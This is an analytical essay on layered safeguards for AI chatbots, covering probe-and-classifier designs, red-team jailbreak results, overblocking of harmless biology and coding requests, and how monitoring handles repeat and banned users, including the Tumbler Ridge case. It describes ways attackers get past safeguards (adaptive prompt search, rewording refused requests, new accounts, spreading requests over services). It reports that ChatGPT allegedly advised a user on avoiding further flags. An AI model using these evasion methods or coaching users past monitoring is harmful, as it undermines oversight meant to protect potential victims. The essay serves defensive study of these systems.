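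The final version replaced the small classifier with a linear probe. While a model writes, it calculates large sets of internal numbers for each token, and the probe reuses them. It multiplies each number by a weight learned in training and adds up the results:

p = σ(w · ψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of internal numbers, w the list of weights and b a constant, while σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1 that the exchange is harmful. The scores are averaged over neighbouring tokens, so that a single odd word does not cause an alarm. The probe costs almost nothing because the model has already done most of the calculation. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system then combines their scores, before conversion into probabilities, with nearly equal weights:

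z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

A red team tried to get each version to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A "high-risk vulnerability" was an attack that got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost, separate checks = 100 | Real traffic refused |
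|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One check on prompt and reply | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Testers found four universal jailbreaks for the separate checks, after an average of 27 hours each, and one for the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. The paid testers found none for the two-classifier system, but outside experts found at least one with substantial effort and automated tools. Nobody found one for the final system in about 1,700 hours of testing.

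Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 design. That saving is convincing, but the gain in security is less certain because each system's rate of high-risk vulnerabilities is based on only a few discoveries. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up about four such vulnerabilities on average, but would turn up one or none more than a tenth of the time by chance alone. The rounds of testing also involved different models, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards along the way.

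The size of the drop in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from the 0.38% published in 2025 to 0.05%. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design, it refused only 0.073% of real traffic. Against that baseline, the drop was about a third.

In Anthropic's design, the second classifier checks only the exchanges that the first one flags, so an attack can succeed by fooling either one. This differs from Reason's Swiss cheese model, in which each layer can block an attack on its own and the attack has to get past them all. If each classifier independently missed 10% of attacks, the pair would miss 10% + 90% × 10% = 19%. Because the second classifier can't catch what the first misses, the first has to be very sensitive. This is practical because a harmless exchange flagged by mistake gets a second check instead of being refused immediately.

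Cunningham and colleagues also provide direct evidence on whether different safeguards miss the same attacks. They compared the scores that safeguards gave to about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. Scores from the probe and a separate classifier matched less closely than scores from two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. All the safeguards had learned from similar data, so the difference seems to come from the probe reading the model's internal numbers instead of its text. The researchers chose the weights for each combination using the same exchanges they tested it on, so all the combinations look somewhat better than they would on new attacks.

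### How Fable 5 sorts requests

By the time Anthropic released Fable 5, its classifiers had to cover cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders use many of the same techniques. Mitchell says a request can be allowed, monitored or blocked. Anthropic trains the classifiers to distinguish four categories, which lead to these outcomes as follows.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
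| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until the company can confirm who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing security updates, teaching | Allow |

Anthropic keeps some techniques with legitimate uses out of the second category and prohibits help with them. Security teams practise evading antivirus software, for example, but the company considers the benefit to attackers much greater. The classifiers do not cover fraud that involves no malicious software, although other safeguards may.

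Monitoring is probably most useful for the low-risk category. One question about which of a company's computers are visible from the internet reveals little, but the same question about 50 companies might show that someone is choosing a target. Anthropic also reviews patterns of use after conversations end, so it has a chance to notice this.

The other layers make a harmful answer less likely, while the fallback to a weaker model, originally Opus 4.8, limits how much dangerous information the answer can contain. It also makes false positives less disruptive, because a programmer whose harmless request triggers a classifier still gets help. This is partly why Anthropic could set such a wide safety margin. But the protection will weaken as fallback models improve. By August 2026, blocked biology requests went to Opus 5.

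### One set of attacks on four flagship models

Anthropic's figures come mostly from tests that the company organised. The best evidence for comparing companies is FAR.AI's July 2026 test of four flagship models, already mentioned for its universal jailbreaks. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) report that they built the test's 1,500 attacks from 67 known techniques and aimed them at 360 harmful goals in five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. Half the goals were plainly malicious, and the rest were technical requests with little legitimate use.

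Running every attack on every goal would have cost too much, so the researchers tested in three rounds. To count as a universal jailbreak, an attack first had to work on at least half of eight goals in a field, then on half of 24 others, and finally on three quarters of all 72.

The estimated cost of finding a way past a model's safeguards ranges from $58 for Grok 4.5 to more than $14,200 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference of at least 240-fold. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the cost for Grok was only $24 in cyberattacks, its weakest field. The estimates assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for ranking the models than for predicting what an attacker would pay.

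The reported number of jailbreaks is probably too low. Three automated graders had to agree that a reply was harmful, relevant and detailed. A check against human judgements showed that they missed 24% of the real successes and wrongly counted 2% of the failed attacks as successes. If these errors were spread evenly, an attack that worked on 90% of the goals would score about 69% and would not count as a jailbreak.

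Timm and colleagues link the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards, which Anthropic introduced with Opus 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI with ChatGPT Agent that July. This is plausible, but the test doesn't prove it. The researchers saw only each service's responses, so they could not tell which safeguard had stopped an attack. The companies' models also differ in many other ways.

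A company's newer model was not always safer than its older one. The expert-guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four fields they produced about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more.

Timm and colleagues recommend that companies make the layers less alike by monitoring a model's hidden reasoning and internal signals as well as its text. They also want filters to consider the whole conversation and developers to test techniques in combination. They warn against relying on text filters alone, because attackers can often get past them by disguising or rephrasing a request.

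An attacker can also switch to a less protected model, so a company's strong layered safeguards prevent the most harm when its model can do something that other models can't.

### Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 under attacks that adapt

FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which are slower and more expensive to run. An independent study from June 2026, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, included them. Franco (2026), of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on 7,826 harmful goals in ten categories, from cybersecurity to harassment. He later added Fable 5.1, which succeeded Fable 5 in September.

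In the adaptive search, another AI model wrote several versions of a request, kept the promising ones and revised them based on the replies. In the persuasion test, it reframed the request once, without feedback. The fixed disguises were ready-made changes to a request's form. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the reply harmful.

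| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive search, share of goals | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Persuasion, share of goals | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises, share of attempts | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| Adaptive search, share of goals that drew a reply | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion, share of goals that drew a reply | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8 in every row, but under adaptive search most of its advantage came from returning nothing. Across the search and persuasion tests, Fable 5 replied 56% of the time, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. When the models did reply, the search succeeded almost equally often on both.

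Franco treats this as evidence that Fable 5 is not much harder to break once it engages. That helps explain where its protection comes from, but empty replies protect people too. The share of all goals that attacks achieve therefore better measures how much harmful output an attacker gets. Some of the empty replies may have been blocks from outside the model, since an ordinary refusal contains words. The study cannot show whether they were, and Franco says it did not model the full set of production safeguards, such as output filters and monitoring.

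The difference between the two models was greatest in cybersecurity, the subject of Fable 5's most publicised classifiers. Adaptive search succeeded on 11.4% of these goals against Opus 4.8 and 0.6% against Fable 5. On some other subjects Fable 5 did no better than Opus 4.8, and on misinformation it did worse. These results fit the idea that extra layers help mainly with the subjects they cover, although Fable 5 also did well on privacy and copyright.

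When Fable 5's classifiers block a cybersecurity request, it goes to a fallback model that was easier to jailbreak on that subject. This is still reasonable if the weaker model's answers are much less dangerous, but it would not help with requests that any model can fulfil.

Fable 5.1's worse results suggest that safeguards may not carry over to the next version, but the size of the decline is uncertain because Franco tested Fable 5.1 with a newer attacking model, which may have been more effective. A stronger attacker would not explain why the success rate of adaptive search attacks on child-safety goals fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. The safeguards therefore seem to have improved in some areas and weakened in others.

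These results are compatible with FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, meaning one fixed attack that works on most goals in a field. Franco's search could write a new prompt for every goal, and it covered many subjects for which companies have not built their strongest layers. Fixed disguises almost never worked in his study either.

### The cost to legitimate users

Extra layers can catch more harmful requests, but they can also block more harmless ones. If any of three safeguards can block a request, and each wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests independently of the others, together they block about 3% of harmless ones. If all three wrongly block the same harmless requests, the total stays at 1%.

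Even if a classifier rarely blocks harmless exchanges, most of the exchanges it blocks can be harmless. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of every million exchanges are dangerous and a classifier catches all of them. If it also blocks 0.05% of the rest, it blocks about 500 harmless exchanges, so 98% of its blocks are mistakes. This may be acceptable if the 10 could have helped someone make a biological weapon, but not if they involved information a search engine would supply.

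An average also doesn't show which users have harmless requests blocked. If all the false positives in that example fell on the 1% of users who work in biology, and those users accounted for 1% of the exchanges, 5% of their exchanges would be blocked. Cunningham and colleagues' probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, which is a sign of this pattern.

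Biologists had a far worse experience with Fable 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked. A user who asked about a laboratory result or a school topic could end up with a weaker model. The company argued that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon help they could not find elsewhere, and that the alternative was to delay the whole release by weeks or months.

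In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote this classifier's constitution with advice from outside experts and retrained the classifier, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic says the new version still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests. If so, most of the earlier fallbacks were unnecessary. But the company did not publish how often the new classifier misses harmful requests, so outsiders cannot tell whether the change weakened security. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, which makes Fable 5 unsuitable for much professional research.

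The case is weaker for the cybersecurity classifier that Anthropic added after Fable 5 was suspended. Anthropic has not said how many more harmless coding and debugging requests the classifier flags. If the technique in Amazon's report was as minor as Anthropic maintains, blocking it prevented little immediate harm, although the classifier may also stop more dangerous variations that nobody has found yet.

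Because of the fallback, most programmers experience only an interruption and perhaps a poorer answer. But if Fable 5 would have noticed a security flaw that the weaker model misses, the flaw may stay in the software for an attacker to find. False positives in this field can therefore reduce security, which is a reason for companies to publish how often they occur.

Checking who is asking could reduce these drawbacks more than adding another classifier would, because it supplies context that the wording of a request lacks. Anthropic now offers verified life scientists access to several of its models with looser biology safeguards. A researcher at a large institute can probably prove their profession easily, while a student or an independent scientist may find it harder. Verified accounts are also more valuable to steal, so the company has to keep checking that the verified person is the one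 using the account.

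## What can monitoring do that a refusal cannot?

A refusal applies to a single request and has almost no consequences for the user, who can reword it and try again. Monitoring can connect the tenth attempt with the first nine, even if each was in a new conversation. The company can then close the account. It can also study the attempts that worked and repair the safeguard to protect against anyone who tries the same method later.

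### The arithmetic of stopping a persistent user

A user whose attempts each have a 1% chance of success will almost certainly succeed eventually if nobody stops them. Suppose each attempt also has a separate 10% chance of getting the account closed. An attempt then ends in a bypass (1%), a closure (10%) or neither (89%), and after "neither" the user is back where they started. If p is the chance of a bypass, c the chance of closure and S the chance of ever succeeding on that account, then

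S = p + (1 − p − c) × S, which gives S = p / (p + c)

Here S is 0.01 / 0.11, or 1 / (1 + 10), which is about 9%. The user cannot raise S by being patient, because the account lasts only about nine attempts on average.

Opening new accounts does help. With ten of them, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (10/11)^10 ≈ 61%

Ten accounts last for about 91 attempts on average, and a user who made 91 attempts without any monitoring would get past the safeguard at least once about 60% of the time. Closing accounts therefore only forces the user to open a new one about every nine attempts, without making the safeguard itself any harder to get past. Opening accounts is easy if an email address is enough, but considerably harder if the company asks for a payment card or an identity document.

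A company gains much more if it can recognise people who return. The last column of the table assumes that the user can open any number of accounts, but that after each closure the company has a 50% chance of recognising them and keeping them out for good.

| Chance that an attempt closes the account | Success with one account | Success with ten accounts | Success with unlimited accounts, if the company recognises half of returns |
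|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 99.9% | 67% |
| 10% | 9% | 61% | 17% |
| 50% | 2% | 18% | 4% |

The speed of review also matters. If reviewers have a backlog and the user can make 20 attempts before the account can be closed, the chance of success on that account rises from 9% to about 26%.

A 10% chance of closure after each refusal would be harsh on honest users, though. A security tester who rewords a legitimate request ten times and is refused each time would have a 65% chance of losing the account. Companies therefore need more than a count of refusals before they close an account.

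### From an automated flag to a decision

After an automated system flags an account at OpenAI, a reviewer decides whether the user broke the company's rules and whether the case warrants a police report. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, describes this process in a February letter to Canada's AI minister. Companies have several possible responses, most of them much milder than a police report.

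| Response | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Tells the user that a safeguard has acted | Fable 5 notifies users when a classifier blocks a request |
| Restriction | Makes later replies more cautious | ChatGPT shares less after warning signs of violence |
| Ban | Closes one account or a group of linked ones | OpenAI banned a cluster of accounts that originated in Russia |
| Safeguard update | Blocks a method for all users | Anthropic trained a new classifier after Amazon's report |
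| Notice to a parent | Brings in an adult near the child | OpenAI alerts parents who have linked their accounts |
| Notice to the police | Brings in people who can act offline | OpenAI reports threats that meet its threshold |

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), OpenAI announced in a post on 30 October 2026 that ChatGPT will respond more conservatively to requests for information with harmful uses when a user's recent chats show warning signs of possible violence. Monitoring can then strengthen the refusal, because the model no longer treats each new chat in isolation. OpenAI also plans to let ChatGPT end conversations in which someone seems to be fixating on violence. Ending a chat would achieve little unless the warning signs carry over to the next one, since WildChat users who re-sent a refused prompt succeeded far more often in a new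 conversation than in the old one.

The Russian case shows how investigators can connect accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a larger operation around a website with copied academic work. Much of the evidence that exposed the operation was outside the chatbot. A refusal would have helped little, because a request to write a post about a think tank looks harmless.

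Repairing a safeguard requires a record of what got past it. In a June 2026 statement reproduced by IT-Online, Anthropic said it introduced 30-day retention of customer data with Fable 5 partly for this purpose, although the change carried "real costs" with customers.

The best-documented repair to Fable 5 shows how quickly a company can act once it knows of a weakness, since the new classifier was ready within three weeks of the government's order. But the repair started with a report from outside researchers, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's monitoring finds such weaknesses itself. Anthropic has since promised to start on temporary countermeasures for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

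A 30-day record is long enough to investigate an attack that lasts a weekend, but it is less useful against a slow one. If a user asks one suspicious question every two weeks for three months, a reviewer will see only two or three of the six or seven questions. A longer record would show more, but it would also expose more private conversations if someone stole the data or a court ordered the company to hand it over.

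### Why most alerts are wrong

Dangerous conversations are so rare that most of a good detector's alerts are wrong, just as most of a classifier's blocks can be. Suppose that 1 conversation in 10,000 is dangerous, and that a detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. A million conversations would contain 100 dangerous ones, of which the detector catches 95. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. The chance that a flagged conversation is dangerous is therefore

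95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94%, or about 1 in 106

Statisticians call this the base-rate problem because the result depends heavily on how common the danger is. Reviewers have more than 10,000 alerts to read, and the 5 conversations the detector missed are no easier to find than before. If ChatGPT's roughly one billion weekly users each had just one conversation a week, a detector like this would produce about 10 million alerts a week.

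Catching more of the dangerous conversations barely changes the proportion of alerts that are correct. If the detector caught 99% of dangerous conversations, 1 alert in 102 would be correct. Reducing the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% helps far more, raising the proportion to about 1 in 12.

Reviewers can remove most of the remaining errors, but not all. Suppose they refer 90% of the dangerous conversations in the original example and 2% of the harmless ones. That would be about 86 dangerous conversations and 200 harmless ones. If every referral went to the police, about seven in ten visits would be to people who posed no danger.

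Tracking accounts over time is a better way to reduce such errors. If 1 account in 10,000 belongs to a dangerous user, and the detector is as accurate as before, one flag raises the chance that an account's user is dangerous from 0.01% to about 0.9%. A second, independent flag raises it to about 47%. But flags on one account are rarely independent. A crime novelist may trigger the detector every day for the same harmless reason, so the tenth flag adds little evidence beyond the first.

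These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has published little real data that could replace them. In the summer of 2025 it was typically reporting about 15 to 30 cases a year to the police, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*. By its own count, it made more than 200 reports in the third quarter of 2026, over 25 times the earlier rate. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for this figure. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the reports concerned a real danger, or how many dangerous users the company missed. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to Constantin (2026) in *ChatGPT teen safety*. The report would be most useful if it included what the police found.

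Some reports have clearly concerned real threats. bzh.life's *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*, citing the German newspaper Bild, describes a 25-year-old man who told ChatGPT that he intended to kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI's systems flagged the messages, an employee read them, and the company told the FBI, which alerted investigators in Florida. A court sentenced him to eight years' probation and banned him from contacting her or owning firearms. If ChatGPT had only refused to help, he would have remained free to act and she would not have known about the threat.

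### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Six of the victims died at the local secondary school. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier.

Over several days in June 2025, she had told the chatbot about scenarios involving gun violence, and an automated system flagged her messages. According to the Wall Street Journal's first report, reproduced by the AI Incident Database (2026), about a dozen employees discussed what to do, and some urged the company's leaders to alert the Canadian police. The leaders decided not to.

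O'Leary confirms the automated flag, the human review and the ban in her letter. She writes that OpenAI "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a police report. Seek Your Sounds quotes the company as saying that, at the time, a case had to involve "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

The detector worked on the user's first account, but she got around the ban with a second one. OpenAI had a system for finding banned users who return, but O'Leary acknowledges that the company discovered the second account only after the shooter's name became public.

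What she did there is less certain. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge school shooter focus on guns* (2026) reports that she went on discussing violence until the day of the attack and overcame some refusals by repeating or rewording her requests. It also reports that ChatGPT advised her on how to avoid another flag. The reporter relied on three unnamed sources and on material he had reviewed from her chat history. OpenAI did not answer his questions, and CityNews' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) reports that the company did not respond to later requests for comment about the article. If the account is accurate, requests that she presented as hypothetical could get past both the refusals and the monitoring.

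OpenAI contacted the police only after the attack. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed this within days of the first news reports, according to MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). The provincial government says that OpenAI representatives met its officials the day after the shooting, at a meeting planned beforehand, and did not mention the account. It says they asked for an RCMP contact a day later.

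### What changed afterwards

OpenAI had already loosened its criteria for reporting users to the police in the months before the letter. It no longer expects a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, because someone can be dangerous without mentioning all three. Experts in mental health and behaviour now help assess difficult cases. O'Leary writes that under the new rules the company would have reported the account it banned in June 2025.

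She also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the automated systems' thresholds. A lower threshold for reports would have helped in June 2025, when OpenAI had the evidence and chose not to pass it on. Over the next eight months, better detection of returning users would have helped.

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year for possible referral to the RCMP (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). In April, Canada's AI safety institute gained access to OpenAI's protocols and was preparing a report on them (meadowlakeNOW, 2026, *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols*). That month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in a letter. British Columbia's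 premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Fortune, 2026).

By November 2026, OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits in a California federal court over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, brought by victims' families, survivors, the province and the school district. The plaintiffs allege that two employees who reviewed the user's account considered the user a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, according to McIntyre (2026), *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*. The province claims that one phone call to the RCMP could have prevented the attack, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*. The province also accuses the company of negligence, selling a defective product, and aiding and abetting the shooting.

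OpenAI denies the allegations and has asked the judge to dismiss all the suits. It argues that it had no duty to warn the police and that the US Constitution protects conversations with a chatbot as it does books and video games. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the user's messages fell from about 30 a day between January and October 2025 to about three a day from November, and that none of the more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school.

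Those figures support OpenAI's claim that it had no specific warning about the school. They do not settle whether it should have reported the account in June 2025, when some of its employees were already worried. They also show the weakness of requiring a named target before reporting an account, a requirement OpenAI has since dropped.

Nobody has established that a report would have prevented the shooting. The police would have had to take it seriously, find the user and have grounds to act. They had already been in contact with the family about mental health and firearms. Western Standard's *BC NDP government retains counsel to pursue legal action against OpenAI* lists that contact among the unanswered questions. A report about the chats might have led officers to see those earlier contacts differently, or it might have changed nothing. In July 2026, the RCMP was still investigating and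 a coroner's inquest had not yet begun.

The chat records would help outsiders judge how well the monitoring worked, but OpenAI wants to keep them sealed, arguing that releasing them could harm the RCMP's investigation. The province and the school district reply that this would hide more than 4,000 pages, and propose blacking out only the sensitive parts. The judge set a hearing for 17 December on a request by the Wall Street Journal's publisher to open the records and OpenAI's request to move the cases to British Columbia.

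### Privacy, false reports and silence

People tell chatbots things they would not tell a friend, and many would be dismayed to learn a stranger had read them. Employees at OpenAI disagreed about how much weight to give this privacy concern. At a meeting in the summer of 2025, staff from various departments reviewed about ten cases to decide what the company should report. Investigators wanted to notify the police far more often, while the legal team argued for more privacy, according to the Journal.

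One reply is that automated systems already process every message, so the serious intrusion begins when a person reads it. A company can reduce that intrusion by setting narrow triggers, restricting which employees see a conversation, and deleting it after a fixed time. But the base-rate problem limits how much these measures can help. In the earlier example, reviewers would read about 105 harmless conversations for every dangerous one they found.

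Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argues that companies should be more open about how they handle these cases rather than report more of them to the police. Companies can do both, and each makes the other more useful. A company that reports more people should publish how often it was right, so that outsiders can judge whether its threshold for reporting is too low or too high.

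Privacy regulators may also demand answers. British Columbia's privacy commissioner is investigating how ChatGPT used personal information in its replies to the Tumbler Ridge shooter, including whether those replies could influence behaviour. The commissioner's office ordered OpenAI to produce documents in September 2026, and the company has asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

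A false report can also do direct harm. OpenAI has warned that an unannounced police visit can distress a young person and their family. The visit may also be dangerous if officers expect an armed attacker.

Two cases from the Journal's investigation show how hard it is to decide whether to report a user. OpenAI told the police about a high-school student in Tennessee who seemed to be planning a school shooting with ChatGPT. It did not report a teenager in Texas who had acted out a shooting at his own school in long role-play sessions with the chatbot, and employees know of no violence by him since. Neither decision can be judged by its outcome alone, because a dangerous person may never get an opportunity to act, and nobody knows what the Tennessee student would have done without the report.

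In many uncertain cases, the company has better options than calling the police or doing nothing. It can restrict the account, offer a crisis line or, if the user is a minor with a linked account, alert a parent, who can ask questions that a reviewer cannot. But some children are in danger from their parents, and Common Sense Media's tests showed that the alerts may arrive late or not at all.

The remaining objection is that people with violent or suicidal thoughts may keep quiet if they believe a chatbot could report them, and then nobody has a chance to direct them to help. This effect is hard to measure because messages that are never sent don't appear in logs. It would matter most if monitoring mainly deterred people in distress, while people planning violence just became more careful.

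Psychotherapists have faced the same problem for decades. One plaintiff, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California case that requires therapists to protect people their patients threaten. He says ChatGPT played a role like a therapist's for some users, including the shooter. OpenAI replies that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

Whatever the court decides about the law, the comparison with therapists supports both sides of the policy argument. Therapy has survived a duty to protect others, so some reporting need not destroy trust. But a therapist knows a small number of patients well, and a company that screens a billion strangers by their messages will make far more mistakes. A narrow, public threshold for reporting would deter fewer users from confiding. OpenAI's threshold covers harm to other people, so a user who confides only suicidal thoughts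 should not trigger a police report, though this can reassure only users who know about it.

### Where monitoring cannot reach

Anyone with a suitable computer can download some language models and run them at home. The developer then has no account to close and no conversation to read. Any safeguards must be built into the model before its release, and a determined user can remove them, for example by retraining the model to stop refusing. Monitoring, like the other layers, therefore prevents the most harm when a company's model can do something that downloadable models cannot.

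Banned users can return through new accounts even on a service that monitors closely, as the Tumbler Ridge case showed. A company can look for shared payment details, devices or writing habits, but innocent people who share a family computer or school network can be mistaken for a banned user. Checking identity documents would be more reliable, but it would end anonymous use for everyone, including people who turn to a chatbot because they are ashamed to ask anyone else.

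Users can also spread their requests over several services. A reader who wants to know how a detective novel ends might ask three bookshops' chatbots about two suspects each. No shop would then see more than two of the six answers. A banned user can also move within minutes to a competitor that has no record of them.

Companies could share information about the people they ban. This would help against organised groups, which reuse the same methods and accounts in many places. But it would make mistakes much worse for individuals. A novelist whom one company bans in error could lose access to every major chatbot and perhaps have no way to find out which company made the mistake.
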